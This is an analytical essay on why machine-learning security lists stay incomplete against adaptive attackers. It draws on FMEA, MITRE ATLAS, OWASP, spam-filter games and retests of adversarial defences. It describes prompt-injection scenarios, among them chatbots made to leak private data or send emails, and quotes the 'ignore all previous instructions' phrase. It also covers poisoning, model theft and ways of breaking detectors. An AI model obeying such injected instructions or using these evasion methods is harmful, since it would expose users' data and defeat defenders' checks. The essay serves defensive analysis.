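# Adaptive attackers and the incompleteness of machine-learning security lists

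## What is a machine-learning failure list, and when would it count as complete?

A machine-learning failure list is a published catalogue of the ways a system built on machine learning can go wrong. Engineers and security teams use these lists as checklists when they design and test a system. Some entries describe natural failures, which nobody intends, such as a classifier trained on sharp photographs misreading foggy ones. Others describe attack-driven failures, which someone causes on purpose. Maintainers keep adding to the lists, and there is a simple argument that they will never be able to stop adding attacks, because attackers invent new techniques in response to defences, whereas natural causes such as fog don't adapt. How much that argument establishes depends on what it would mean for a list to be complete, and that depends on how engineers use it.

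### The worksheet and its missing rows

Lists of failures are much older than machine learning. Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. Engineers later applied it to the space shuttle, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of safety-engineering methods for machine learning. A failure mode is a way a component or system can fail to do what it should. A team using FMEA breaks the system into functions or steps, asks how each could go wrong, and records each answer in its own row of a worksheet. For each failure mode, the team then lists the effect, the cause and the controls that might catch it, and rates severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), usually from 1 to 10.

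*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines the last rating as *lack* of detectability, so that a higher number is worse on every scale. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. Its detection scale runs from a chance below one in ten thousand that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance above one in five. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number,

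$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D,$$

and the team deals with the highest numbers first. For a hospital that buys a classifier to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, two rows might look like this (the ratings are invented):

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads scans from a new machine | New images differ from the training images | Missed diagnosis | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
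| Misreads a doctored scan | Someone adds faint noise to the image | Missed diagnosis | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

FMEA is a way of processing failure modes that a team has already identified, so the team needs another source for them. For a pump, engineers can draw on decades of breakdowns. Machine learning has a shorter record and a fast-moving literature. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) counted more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks alone, and remarked that practitioners had trouble keeping up. A team filling in a worksheet therefore starts from a list that someone else has compiled. For example, Microsoft's guidance for writing a threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do), *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, is openly organised around the catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues.

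A missing entry is worse than a bad rating. If the hospital's team underrates the doctored scan, the row is still there and a colleague can dispute the 2. If the list lacks an entry and nobody thinks of the failure independently, the sheet has no row for it, and the failure gets no rating, control or test. Nothing on the sheet shows the gap, because an FMEA has no total that would come out wrong. Suppose the hospital's list covers only misread scans. A competitor could copy the classifier by sending it thousands of images and recording the answers. Every answer might be correct, so no row about misread scans would prompt the team to limit or log the queries. Someone with a security background might well think of this anyway, but a checklist is meant to make the result depend less on who is on the team.

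Recent versions of the method are meant to widen the starting list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers failures from data, models, tools, organisations, governance and adversarial conditions, and links each failure mode to typical causes, observable signals and controls. It also allows for extra failures in planning and action when the system is an agent, meaning one that acts with some independence.

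### The 2019 catalogue

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard compiled the 17-entry list behind Microsoft's guidance. Eleven entries are intentional failures, where an active adversary tries to subvert the system. The other six are unintentional failures, where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

Two of the intentional entries show how much attacks can differ. In *data poisoning*, the attacker contaminates a model's training data so that the model gives answers the attacker wants. In the catalogue's example, researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8% to a medical dataset for predicting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In *model theft*, which the catalogue lists as model stealing, the attacker rebuilds a model by querying it and studying the answers. Researchers recovered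 a credit-risk model from the machine-learning service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes.

The doctored X-ray belongs to a third family, *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. The catalogue lists most of these under "perturbation attacks" and has a separate entry for physical objects, such as patterned sunglasses that defeat face recognition.

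One unintentional failure on the list is distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from conditions in testing. Researchers trained two software agents to reach a goal in a simulation without touching lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it. Another is common corruption, where fog, noise or a change in brightness markedly reduces image-recognition performance.

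For each attack, the catalogue also records whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker must know about the model, and whether the attacker breaks any access rule in the traditional sense. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks no such rule and sends queries or data much as any customer would. This is partly why a team relying only on conventional security habits, which centre on unauthorised access, could miss them.

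The same weakness in a model can cause both intentional and unintentional failures, even though the list puts them under separate headings. "Natural adversarial examples", which are inputs that fool a model although nobody has tampered with them, count as unintentional. If someone went looking for the same weakness in order to do harm, the failure would be intentional.

Siva Kumar and colleagues called their catalogue a "living document" that might not be complete, and promised updates as people discovered more failure modes. This caveat covers natural failures as well as attacks, so it doesn't support the idea that attacks in particular cannot be listed in full. Microsoft's security testers repeated the caveat six years later when they published a separate taxonomy for AI agents. In Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), they called it a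 first iteration, "like all taxonomies", again referring to both safety and security failures.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP top tens

None of the 17 entries in the 2019 catalogue is called *prompt injection*, the attack that now dominates discussion of language models. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or hide them in a web page or document that the model later reads for someone else (indirect injection).

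Two families of lists now give it a prominent place. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which grew out of a catalogue that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020. ATLAS covers only attacks. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's aim, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The column lists techniques for achieving that aim, some of which have variants called sub-techniques. Outsiders can propose additions, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for contributing to recent updates, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase.

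According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, every technique in ATLAS is based on published research or a documented incident, and the May 2026 release held about 101 techniques under 16 tactics. Because an attack enters ATLAS only after somebody has demonstrated it, the list necessarily lags behind attackers.

A single entry is short. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) has a definition of a few sentences. According to the entry, injected text can give an attacker a foothold for further steps, and the injection can be direct, indirect, or triggered by a user's action or a system event. Indirect injection also has its own sub-technique page, MITRE's *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001).

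OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its top ten security risks in web applications. It also publishes a top ten for applications built on large language models, and released the third version in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with this version and describes its contents as explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. This makes its entries longer and more practical than those in ATLAS. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the preceding edition, includes a scenario in which an attacker instructs a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails. In another, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model insert an image link that leaks the conversation.

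A third scenario in the same entry has no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it triggers it by using a language model. OWASP counts this as prompt injection too, so a single entry can cover both attacks and accidents. The number of OWASP entries is therefore an imperfect measure of attackers' inventiveness.

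A more basic reason for care with a top ten is that it stops at ten. OWASP's *A11:2021*, a supplement to the list for web applications, describes that list as "innately limited to the ten most significant risks" and names some that narrowly missed, such as memory-management errors. In its advice on using the same list as a standard, OWASP calls it primarily an awareness document and "the bare minimum" for testing. These statements concern the web list, but the list for language models has the same format and therefore the same limit. The ranking method also affects which risks are included. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, first in the 2026 edition, would have missed the ten if OWASP had ranked by raw incident counts.

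A top ten ranks priorities and isn't meant to be exhaustive. Adding an entry means dropping or merging another, and the dropped risk usually still exists. ATLAS has no fixed length, so an addition there is better evidence that somebody has found or documented something new.

### Three meanings of "complete"

An *entry* is one item on a list, such as "prompt injection". An *instance* is one concrete attack or failure that falls under an entry, such as a specific sentence that someone typed into a bank's chatbot. People who say that a list is or isn't complete may be talking about entries or instances, and they can mean at least three different things by "complete".

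In the strictest sense, a complete list would contain every instance of failure, which is impossible. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction of them worked as attacks, nobody could write them all down. Nor could anyone list every foggy photograph that might cause a natural failure. If "a security list can never be finished" meant this, it would be true, but it would be equally true of natural failures and of no interest to anyone filling in a worksheet.

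A more useful reading is that every instance falls under some entry. Write $L$ for the list and $A_t$ for all the attacks and failures that people know of at time $t$. The list covers them if

$$\forall a \in A_t \;\; \exists e \in L : a \text{ falls under } e.$$

One can check whether a failure list is complete for the known incidents by looking for any that lack an entry. The answer holds only for the date of the check.

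On the third reading, a complete list is a *closed list*, meaning that it will never need a new entry. The condition above must also hold at every later time with $L$ unchanged, even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A single new kind of attack shows that a list was not closed, but the question stays open however many years pass without one.

Suppose a list has an entry for direct prompt injection, and an attacker rewrites the familiar request to ignore all previous instructions as a poem in Portuguese. The list is incomplete on the first reading because this instance is new. The poem doesn't affect the list's completeness on the other two readings, because it falls under the existing entry, and an engineer who took that entry seriously would already have restricted what the chatbot can do when an injection succeeds.

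Direct prompt injection fits reasonably well under the 2019 catalogue's entry for reprogramming, in which an adversary uses a specially crafted query to turn a system to a task its creator never intended. Indirect prompt injection does not fit under reprogramming or perturbation, because the user's query is innocent. It is not poisoning, because the attacker has not touched the training data, and it does not fit the supply-chain entry, because the model arrived from its supplier intact. The catalogue was therefore not closed, even if it covered every attack known when it appeared.

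Broader entries would let the catalogue cover more failures, but they would tell an engineer less. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for automotive electronics, argues that faults in a machine-learning component all lead to one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". This is a reasonable description of safety failures, and a list with that single entry would already cover misread road signs. But it would be useless as a checklist because it points to no cause and no control. It would also miss some attacks, such as model theft, where all the outputs can be correct. A still wider entry, such as "the system does something its owner does not want", would include theft but tell the engineer even less.

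So the third reading needs a condition for when a failure requires a new entry. A sensible condition is that a competent engineer using the existing entries would not find the failure's cause and a suitable control. The claim that attacks can never be listed in full is worth arguing about only when completeness is judged this way.

The condition leaves room for judgement, and publishers apply it differently. MITRE files indirect injection as a sub-technique under an existing technique. OWASP, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), widened its prompt-injection entry in the latest edition to include attacks that cross from one medium to another, such as instructions hidden in images or audio. Another publisher could have made either kind of attack a new top-level entry, so the same discovery can lengthen one list but not another.

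## Why do attack-driven failures behave differently from natural ones?

A list can grow because its publisher splits an entry in two or because a failure turns up that no entry covers. How often to expect uncovered failures depends on what causes them. A team can estimate from its own records how much the list is missing if the list doesn't affect what causes the failures, but those records are a much poorer guide when an attacker studies the defence and looks for a way around it.

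### Estimating what a list of natural failures is missing

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray classifier has logged 200 misread scans and sorted them by type, such as fogged images or unusual implants. Six of the types have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, puts the chance that the next failure belongs to a type not yet in the log at

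$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types seen once and $N$ is the number of failures seen.

We can use a log to estimate how often types of failure not yet in it will appear. Suppose we remove one of the 200 failures at random. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if it occurred once, which is true of six of the 200. So a failure picked from this log is new relative to the others 3% of the time, and if the next failure comes from the same source, it should be new about as often.

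Good–Turing estimates the share of failures that come from unseen types, but not how many such types exist. The missing 3% could be a single type or a thousand very rare ones, so the estimate can't show that a list of natural failures is complete. Knowing the share is probably more useful to the hospital, though. If the 200 misreadings occurred in 100,000 scans and the hospital fixes every type it has seen, it should expect roughly six misreadings in the next 100,000.

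This assumes that failures arrive independently and in fixed proportions from a source that isn't affected by the list. Fog doesn't become more common because an engineer has dealt with blur, but an attacker has more reason to try something unfamiliar once the familiar attacks stop working. A log of 200 attacks in which six types appeared only once would also give an estimate of 3%, but after the hospital had fixed all the known types, every later successful attack could be of a new type.

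### Ten failure modes and one attacker

Suppose a system has ten failure modes, which account for 40, 20, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of its natural failures. Blocking the first eight would prevent 97% of natural failures. Most engineers would be pleased with that and could reasonably leave the last two modes for later.

Now suppose an attacker can trigger any of the ten failures on purpose and gains $20,000 from one success. Triggering the first costs $1,000, the second $2,000, and so on up to $10,000 for the tenth. The attacker needs only one of them to work and has no reason to care how often each occurs naturally.

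| Modes blocked | Natural failures left | Attacker's cheapest opening | Attacker's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | First | $19,000 |
| First four | 22% | Fifth | $15,000 |
| First eight | 3% | Ninth | $11,000 |
| First nine | 1% | Tenth | $10,000 |
| All ten | 0% | None of the ten | None |

With eight modes blocked, the attacker takes the ninth. The team's work has added $8,000 to the attacker's costs without preventing the attack.

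More generally, let $D$ be the set of modes that the team has blocked and $q_m$ the share of natural failures that mode $m$ causes. The share of natural failures left is

$$R(D) = \sum_{m \notin D} q_m ,$$

and the $q_m$ stay the same whatever the team puts in $D$. An attacker who gains $v$ from a success, and for whom mode $m$ works with probability $p_m$ and costs $c_m$, chooses

$$m^*(D) = \arg\max_{m \notin D} \left( p_m v - c_m \right)$$

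and attacks only if the maximum is above zero. Game theorists call this a *best response*, meaning the choice that pays most given what the other side has done. Blocking one more mode always removes that mode's share of natural failures. It may remove no attacks at all, or it may remove every attack if that mode was the last one worth using.

So far, the attacker has only switched between modes that a list of all ten would cover. The list needs another entry only if someone finds an eleventh mode. Suppose one exists that would cost $5,000 to use, and a search has a 20% chance of finding it. While the first mode is open, attackers have no reason to search, because the first mode is cheaper. Once the team has blocked all ten, finding the eleventh is worth $15,000, so it is worth spending up to $3,000 on the search. Defences can therefore lead to new techniques even if attackers don't seek novelty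 for its own sake.

Attackers have a reason to search for new failures, but the argument so far doesn't establish that there are any to find. If the system really had only ten ways to fail, an attacker would never find an eleventh, however much they spent on searching.

In machine learning, there is at least some reason to expect that attackers will find openings a security list doesn't cover. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, that the usual theoretical guarantee for a trained model covers only its expected loss, which is its average error on inputs from the same source as the training data. A model can be 100% accurate by this standard and still get many inputs wrong, provided those inputs practically never occur. A test on natural data will almost never include such inputs, but an attacker can look for them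 deliberately. This is a good argument that attackers will not run out of inputs that fool the model, but a weaker argument that the list will keep needing new entries, because a single entry for adversarial examples could cover all of these inputs.

### Spam filters and the first formal models

Spammers were adapting to filters well before anyone modeled this behavior. They defeated early filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation, and when filters caught these tricks, they switched to others. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. They knew of no earlier systematic approach, and a later study with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), calls their work pioneering. The later study gives a similar example from fraud,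 in which criminals learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to frequent small ones.

The filter in the 2004 game is a naive Bayes classifier. It learns how strongly each word points towards spam or towards legitimate mail, adds up the evidence in a message, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If $x$ is the original message, $x'$ its cheapest successful disguise, $W(x, x')$ the cost of the changes and $\Delta U_A$ the spammer's gain from getting through, the spammer sends

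$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if the filter flags } x \text{ and } W(x, x') < \Delta U_A, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the same kind of choice as choosing the ninth failure mode, and here too the attack must benefit the attacker. For example, a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this out on messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 2,412 were legitimate and 481 were spam. Getting a spam message through was worth 20 units to the simulated spammer and adding a word cost one unit, so the spammer could afford up to 20 extra words. In other versions, the cost depended on the length of the added words, or the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The researchers also built an adversary-aware filter, which considers whether each incoming message might be a disguised version of some spam message.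 With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages, out of 481:

| What the spammer does | Missed by standard filter | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Substitutes synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter almost completely undid the damage from added words. However, its designers had given it the kind of change the spammer could make and the cost of each change, and the spammer was still planning against the standard filter. The result is good evidence that a defender can handle adaptation within a kind of attack already on the list, but little evidence about how it would handle a new kind.

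When the spammer and the filter took repeated turns, with the spammer restricted to adding words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer used a set of innocent-looking words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them, and returned to them once the filter stopped treating them as suspicious. Adaptation could therefore continue indefinitely without producing a new technique, so an arms race alone doesn't show that a list must keep growing.

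Dalvi and colleagues nevertheless expected that such filters would always need regular human intervention, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. That seems plausible, but it was their judgement about real spammers and didn't follow from the model, in which the spammer had a fixed set of moves.

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended the game to attackers who interfere with training, building on a taxonomy they first published in 2006. Many learning methods rely on what they call the *stationarity assumption*, that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Real data often violate this assumption anyway, but an attacker who controls some of the data can violate it on purpose. In one of their examples, a spammer wants to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless emails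 that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts are identical to a filter that only counts single words. If the filter retrains on the harmless emails before the advertisement arrives, it may let the advertisement through.

An attacker could use the same trick on the hospital's failure log. Adding 200 copies of one familiar attack would leave six one-off types among 400 failures and halve the Good–Turing estimate to 1.5%. The list would look more complete even though the remaining vulnerabilities had not changed.

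### The occurrence rating in FMEA

An FMEA occurrence rating, which records how often a failure happens, is useful for planning only if next year's frequency resembles last year's and doesn't depend on what the team does about the other failures on the list. Natural failures often meet these conditions closely enough, but attacks by people who watch the defence do not.

The hospital's row for a doctored scan had a risk priority number of 144. Suppose the sheet also has a row for someone swapping two patients' image files, with ratings of 8 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for a priority of 40. The hospital installs a check for faint noise, which lowers the detection rating for doctored scans from 9 to 3 and their priority to 48. An attacker who wants a missed diagnosis now has a reason to swap files instead. If the occurrence rating for swapping rises from 1 to 4, its priority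 rises to 160, even though the hospital has changed nothing about how it stores or transfers files.

Multiplying the ratings together can also underestimate the harm, because an attacker can choose to attack when it would do the most damage. Suppose attacks occur on half of all days, and an attack would cause 100 units of damage on half of all days and none on the others. Multiplying the averages gives $0.5 \times 50 = 25$ units a day, but if the attacker picks only the damaging days, the real figure is 50.

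Even an accurate record of past attacks can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, constructed a record in which attacks of type A succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 and attacks of type B succeeded 110 times out of 1,011. A defender with money for one improvement would naturally spend it on A. But the record mixes two groups of attackers:

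| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| Both together | 46% | 11% |

B works better for both skilled and unskilled attackers. It looks worse in the combined record only because unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. Strengthening the defence against A would push skilled attackers towards B, which works better for them. These figures are hypothetical, but a company's log of prompt injections could easily have the same problem if it combines attempts by curious customers with those by professional criminals.

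### The dispute over attack probabilities

Brown and Cox were taking part in an argument about how the US Department of Homeland Security should assess terrorism. The department used probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods with roots in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. A common version of the formula is

$$\text{Risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C,$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability of an attack (the threat), $P(S \mid A)$ is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs (the vulnerability), and $C$ is the loss if it succeeds (the consequence). Like the risk priority number, it multiplies together ratings that someone has assigned separately.

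In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council objected to the department's approach to bioterrorism. The committee said that terrorists watch defensive preparations, so their decisions should be derived from a model of their goals. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula partly because it omits correlations among its three terms, which can reverse the ranking of risks.

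Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended assigning probabilities to attacks, mainly against the committee. They accepted that terrorists adapt, but replied that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorists as much as for engineered systems. In their view, analysts should estimate probabilities given the present defences and the attackers' present motives and capabilities, then reassess them after a new defence goes in. Because it is very hard to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues would often show decision-makers the revised figure next to the old one.

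They also had a good argument for using numbers instead of words. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A worksheet that rates an attack as "moderately likely" can be misunderstood in the same way.

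Brown and Cox replied that reassessment isn't enough, because the estimate can change what the attacker does. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, skips the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the third. The two attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and attempts whatever they consider most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack happens, but a random ranking would have been equally accurate.

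Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. On these figures the attacker should prefer B, so the defender should protect B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, the attacker switches to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are then

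$$\begin{aligned}
\text{protect B only:} \quad & 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000, \\
\text{protect both:} \quad & 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is less than 7%, but the recommendation has flipped because of research that the defender never sees.

Brown and Cox go too far when they add that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can research both plans. In their example, research makes the attacker more dangerous, raising the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. They reason that an attacker who can do research calls off hopeless attacks, and this does reduce the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%. But all of those attempts succeed, whereas an attacker who can't do any research always tries B and succeeds 60% of the time.

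Ezell then objected in a letter that toy examples didn't prove the proposed methods would scale to real risk analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how large the error usually is. Their empirical support is that experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts have tended to do slightly worse than random guessing, which may or may not carry over to computer security.

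Analysts can keep threat, vulnerability and consequences as terms without treating them as fixed numbers to multiply. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called risk as a function of the three "a philosophically suitable framework", and a function need not be a simple product. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox instead favoured having the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose a defence with those responses in mind. The adversary-aware spam filter does much the same on a small scale.

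Neither side of this dispute gives someone maintaining a failure list a way to account for unlisted attacks. The maintainer can reassess the probability of every listed attack after each new defence, or work out which one is the attacker's best response, but both methods cover only attacks already on the list.

### Rating the attacker's effort

Another option is to estimate how hard an attack would be rather than how often it happens. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, uses a rating of *attack feasibility*. One of the methods it describes bases the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, and equipment an attack requires, and on the attacker's window of opportunity. For the doctored X-ray, a team would ask whether the attacker needs a copy of the classifier, access to the hospital's network, or weeks of a specialist's time. Engineers can investigate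 these questions without guessing how many people want to harm a patient.

In 2014, Schmittner and colleagues proposed failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which stays closer to the FMEA worksheet but adds attackers and vulnerabilities to the usual columns. Analysts rate the likelihood of an attack from the attacker's motivation and capabilities and from how reachable and unusual the system is. This brings back some guesswork about intentions, which a pure feasibility rating avoids.

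In the best-response model, a feasibility rating is roughly an estimate of the cost $c_m$, while an occurrence rating estimates the outcome of everybody's choices. The cost usually changes less than the outcome. Installing a noise check at the hospital makes file swapping more attractive but no easier, so a feasibility rating for swapping would have been just as high before the check was installed, and the team could have anticipated the problem. Feasibility ratings do go out of date, for example when someone publishes a program that carries out an attack that used to require a specialist. They also apply only to attacks already on the sheet.

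### Natural causes change too

The comparison so far has somewhat overstated how complete a list of natural failures can be. Like attacks, natural failures cannot be listed once and for all. Hospitals buy new scanners, diseases spread to new places, and patient populations change. Any of these changes could bring a type of failure that nobody has seen, and the 3% estimate holds only while the mix of scans stays the same.

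Despite this objection, a narrower difference remains, because attackers change their data in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues explained why the learning methods then available for *concept drift*, the gradual change of data over time, don't solve the spam problem. Those methods allow the source of the data to change, but not in a way that depends on the classifier. A new scanner may well make the hospital's model fail, but the hospital didn't buy it for that reason. The hospital also knows when the scanner arrives, so it can retest, log the new failures and calculate a fresh estimate, whereas attackers give no notice when they change their plans.

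In the spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a few well-chosen words did far more damage to a filter than switching to a different collection of email. To imitate ordinary drift, they trained filters on the linguistics list and used them on a separate collection of 1,431 emails, whose legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. The results were only marginally worse than with filters trained on the second collection. On the linguistics list itself, however, a spammer allowed to add up to 20 words got every message past the standard filter. This doesn't show that natural drift is generally harmless, since the two collections may have been alike, and fog can ruin an image classifier.

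People with no hostile purpose also react to a system. If the X-ray classifier keeps rejecting blurred scans, staff might start sharpening images before they submit them, and the sharpening could cause a new type of misreading. Nobody intends these misreadings, so they count as natural failures, but they result from a response to the defence and would make a Good–Turing estimate unreliable in the same way as an attack. So the important distinction is whether the cause of a failure responds to the defence. Attackers are the clearest case because they respond in order to get past it.

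### Attackers have limited means

The other objection is that real attackers are unlike the ones in the models. They have limited money, skill and access, and many of them probably never adapt. For attackers who send the same message to everyone, past frequency may be a good guide to the future.

The best-response model already allows for limited money. In the ten-mode example, an attacker who gains only $8,500 from a success gives up once the team has blocked the first eight modes, because the ninth costs $9,000. If every attacker were like this, the list of eight would be effectively complete, though still not closed. Restrictions on what an attacker can change also help the defender. The standard spam filter caught none of the 481 messages when the spammer could add any word, and 73 when the spammer had to use synonyms, which still left 85% undetected.

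Attackers may also lack information. The 2004 model assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. They presented efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data. So, at least for simple classifiers, an attacker who doesn't know the defence has more work to do but can still succeed.

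Other limits on attackers depend on the application, a point Huang, Joseph and colleagues also stress in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Barreno and colleagues mention that an attacker who contributes training data often can't choose the labels, for instance when people label the data carefully by hand. But they generally assume a well-informed attacker, because overestimating attackers is safer than underestimating them. This is sensible when designing a defence, but it makes their analysis a poor basis for predicting how many attacks will occur, which they weren't trying to do.

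Malware shows how tightly practical constraints can limit an attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel to another valid colour and still have a valid picture. Malware authors have a harder job, according to Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, because the altered program still has to do its damage. Replacing an instruction that writes to a file with one that reads from it could make the malware useless. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this difficulty a major reason most research on adversarial examples has used images, even though real adversaries are much more common in malware. Some changes to malware are still easy. Adding strings of text to the end of the file is much easier than inserting new system calls, so an attacker would try that first.

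Costs therefore reduce the number of attacks and influence which ones occur. How long they keep an attacker out is less certain, because one attacker can use a technique that another found. In the ten-mode example, the attacker with $8,500 to gain could not justify a $3,000 search with a 20% chance of success, since finding the eleventh mode would be worth only $3,500. The attacker with $20,000 to gain might take the chance. If that attacker finds the eleventh mode and publishes it, the first attacker can use it for $5,000 and make a profit without paying for the search.

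## What happens when a defence meets an attacker who knows how it works?

The best-response model does not predict how often an attacker who studies a defence will find a way past it. Researchers can measure this by attacking defences themselves. Since 2017, several teams have retested published defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences were much weaker than their designers had reported.

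### Retests of image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven earlier papers. A detector is meant to flag altered images so that the classifier can reject them. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its type but has never seen the trained version, and one who knows everything about it. Even when the attacker was unaware of them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

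One of the better detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew the detector fully got past it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. An attacker who knew the type of detector but not the trained version still succeeded 98% of the time, so keeping the trained version secret helped the defender very little.

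A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They left out two defences that came with mathematical guarantees. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Attackers usually rely on the model's gradient, which shows which small changes to an image would most increase the model's error. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient but did not stop small changes from causing errors. Athalye and colleagues developed ways to recover a usable gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

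Almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen recent defences from major conferences and still got past all of them, at least in part. Designers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

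For nine of the defences from 2018 and 2020, the table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

| Defence | Retested by | First reported | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resizing and padding images at random | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
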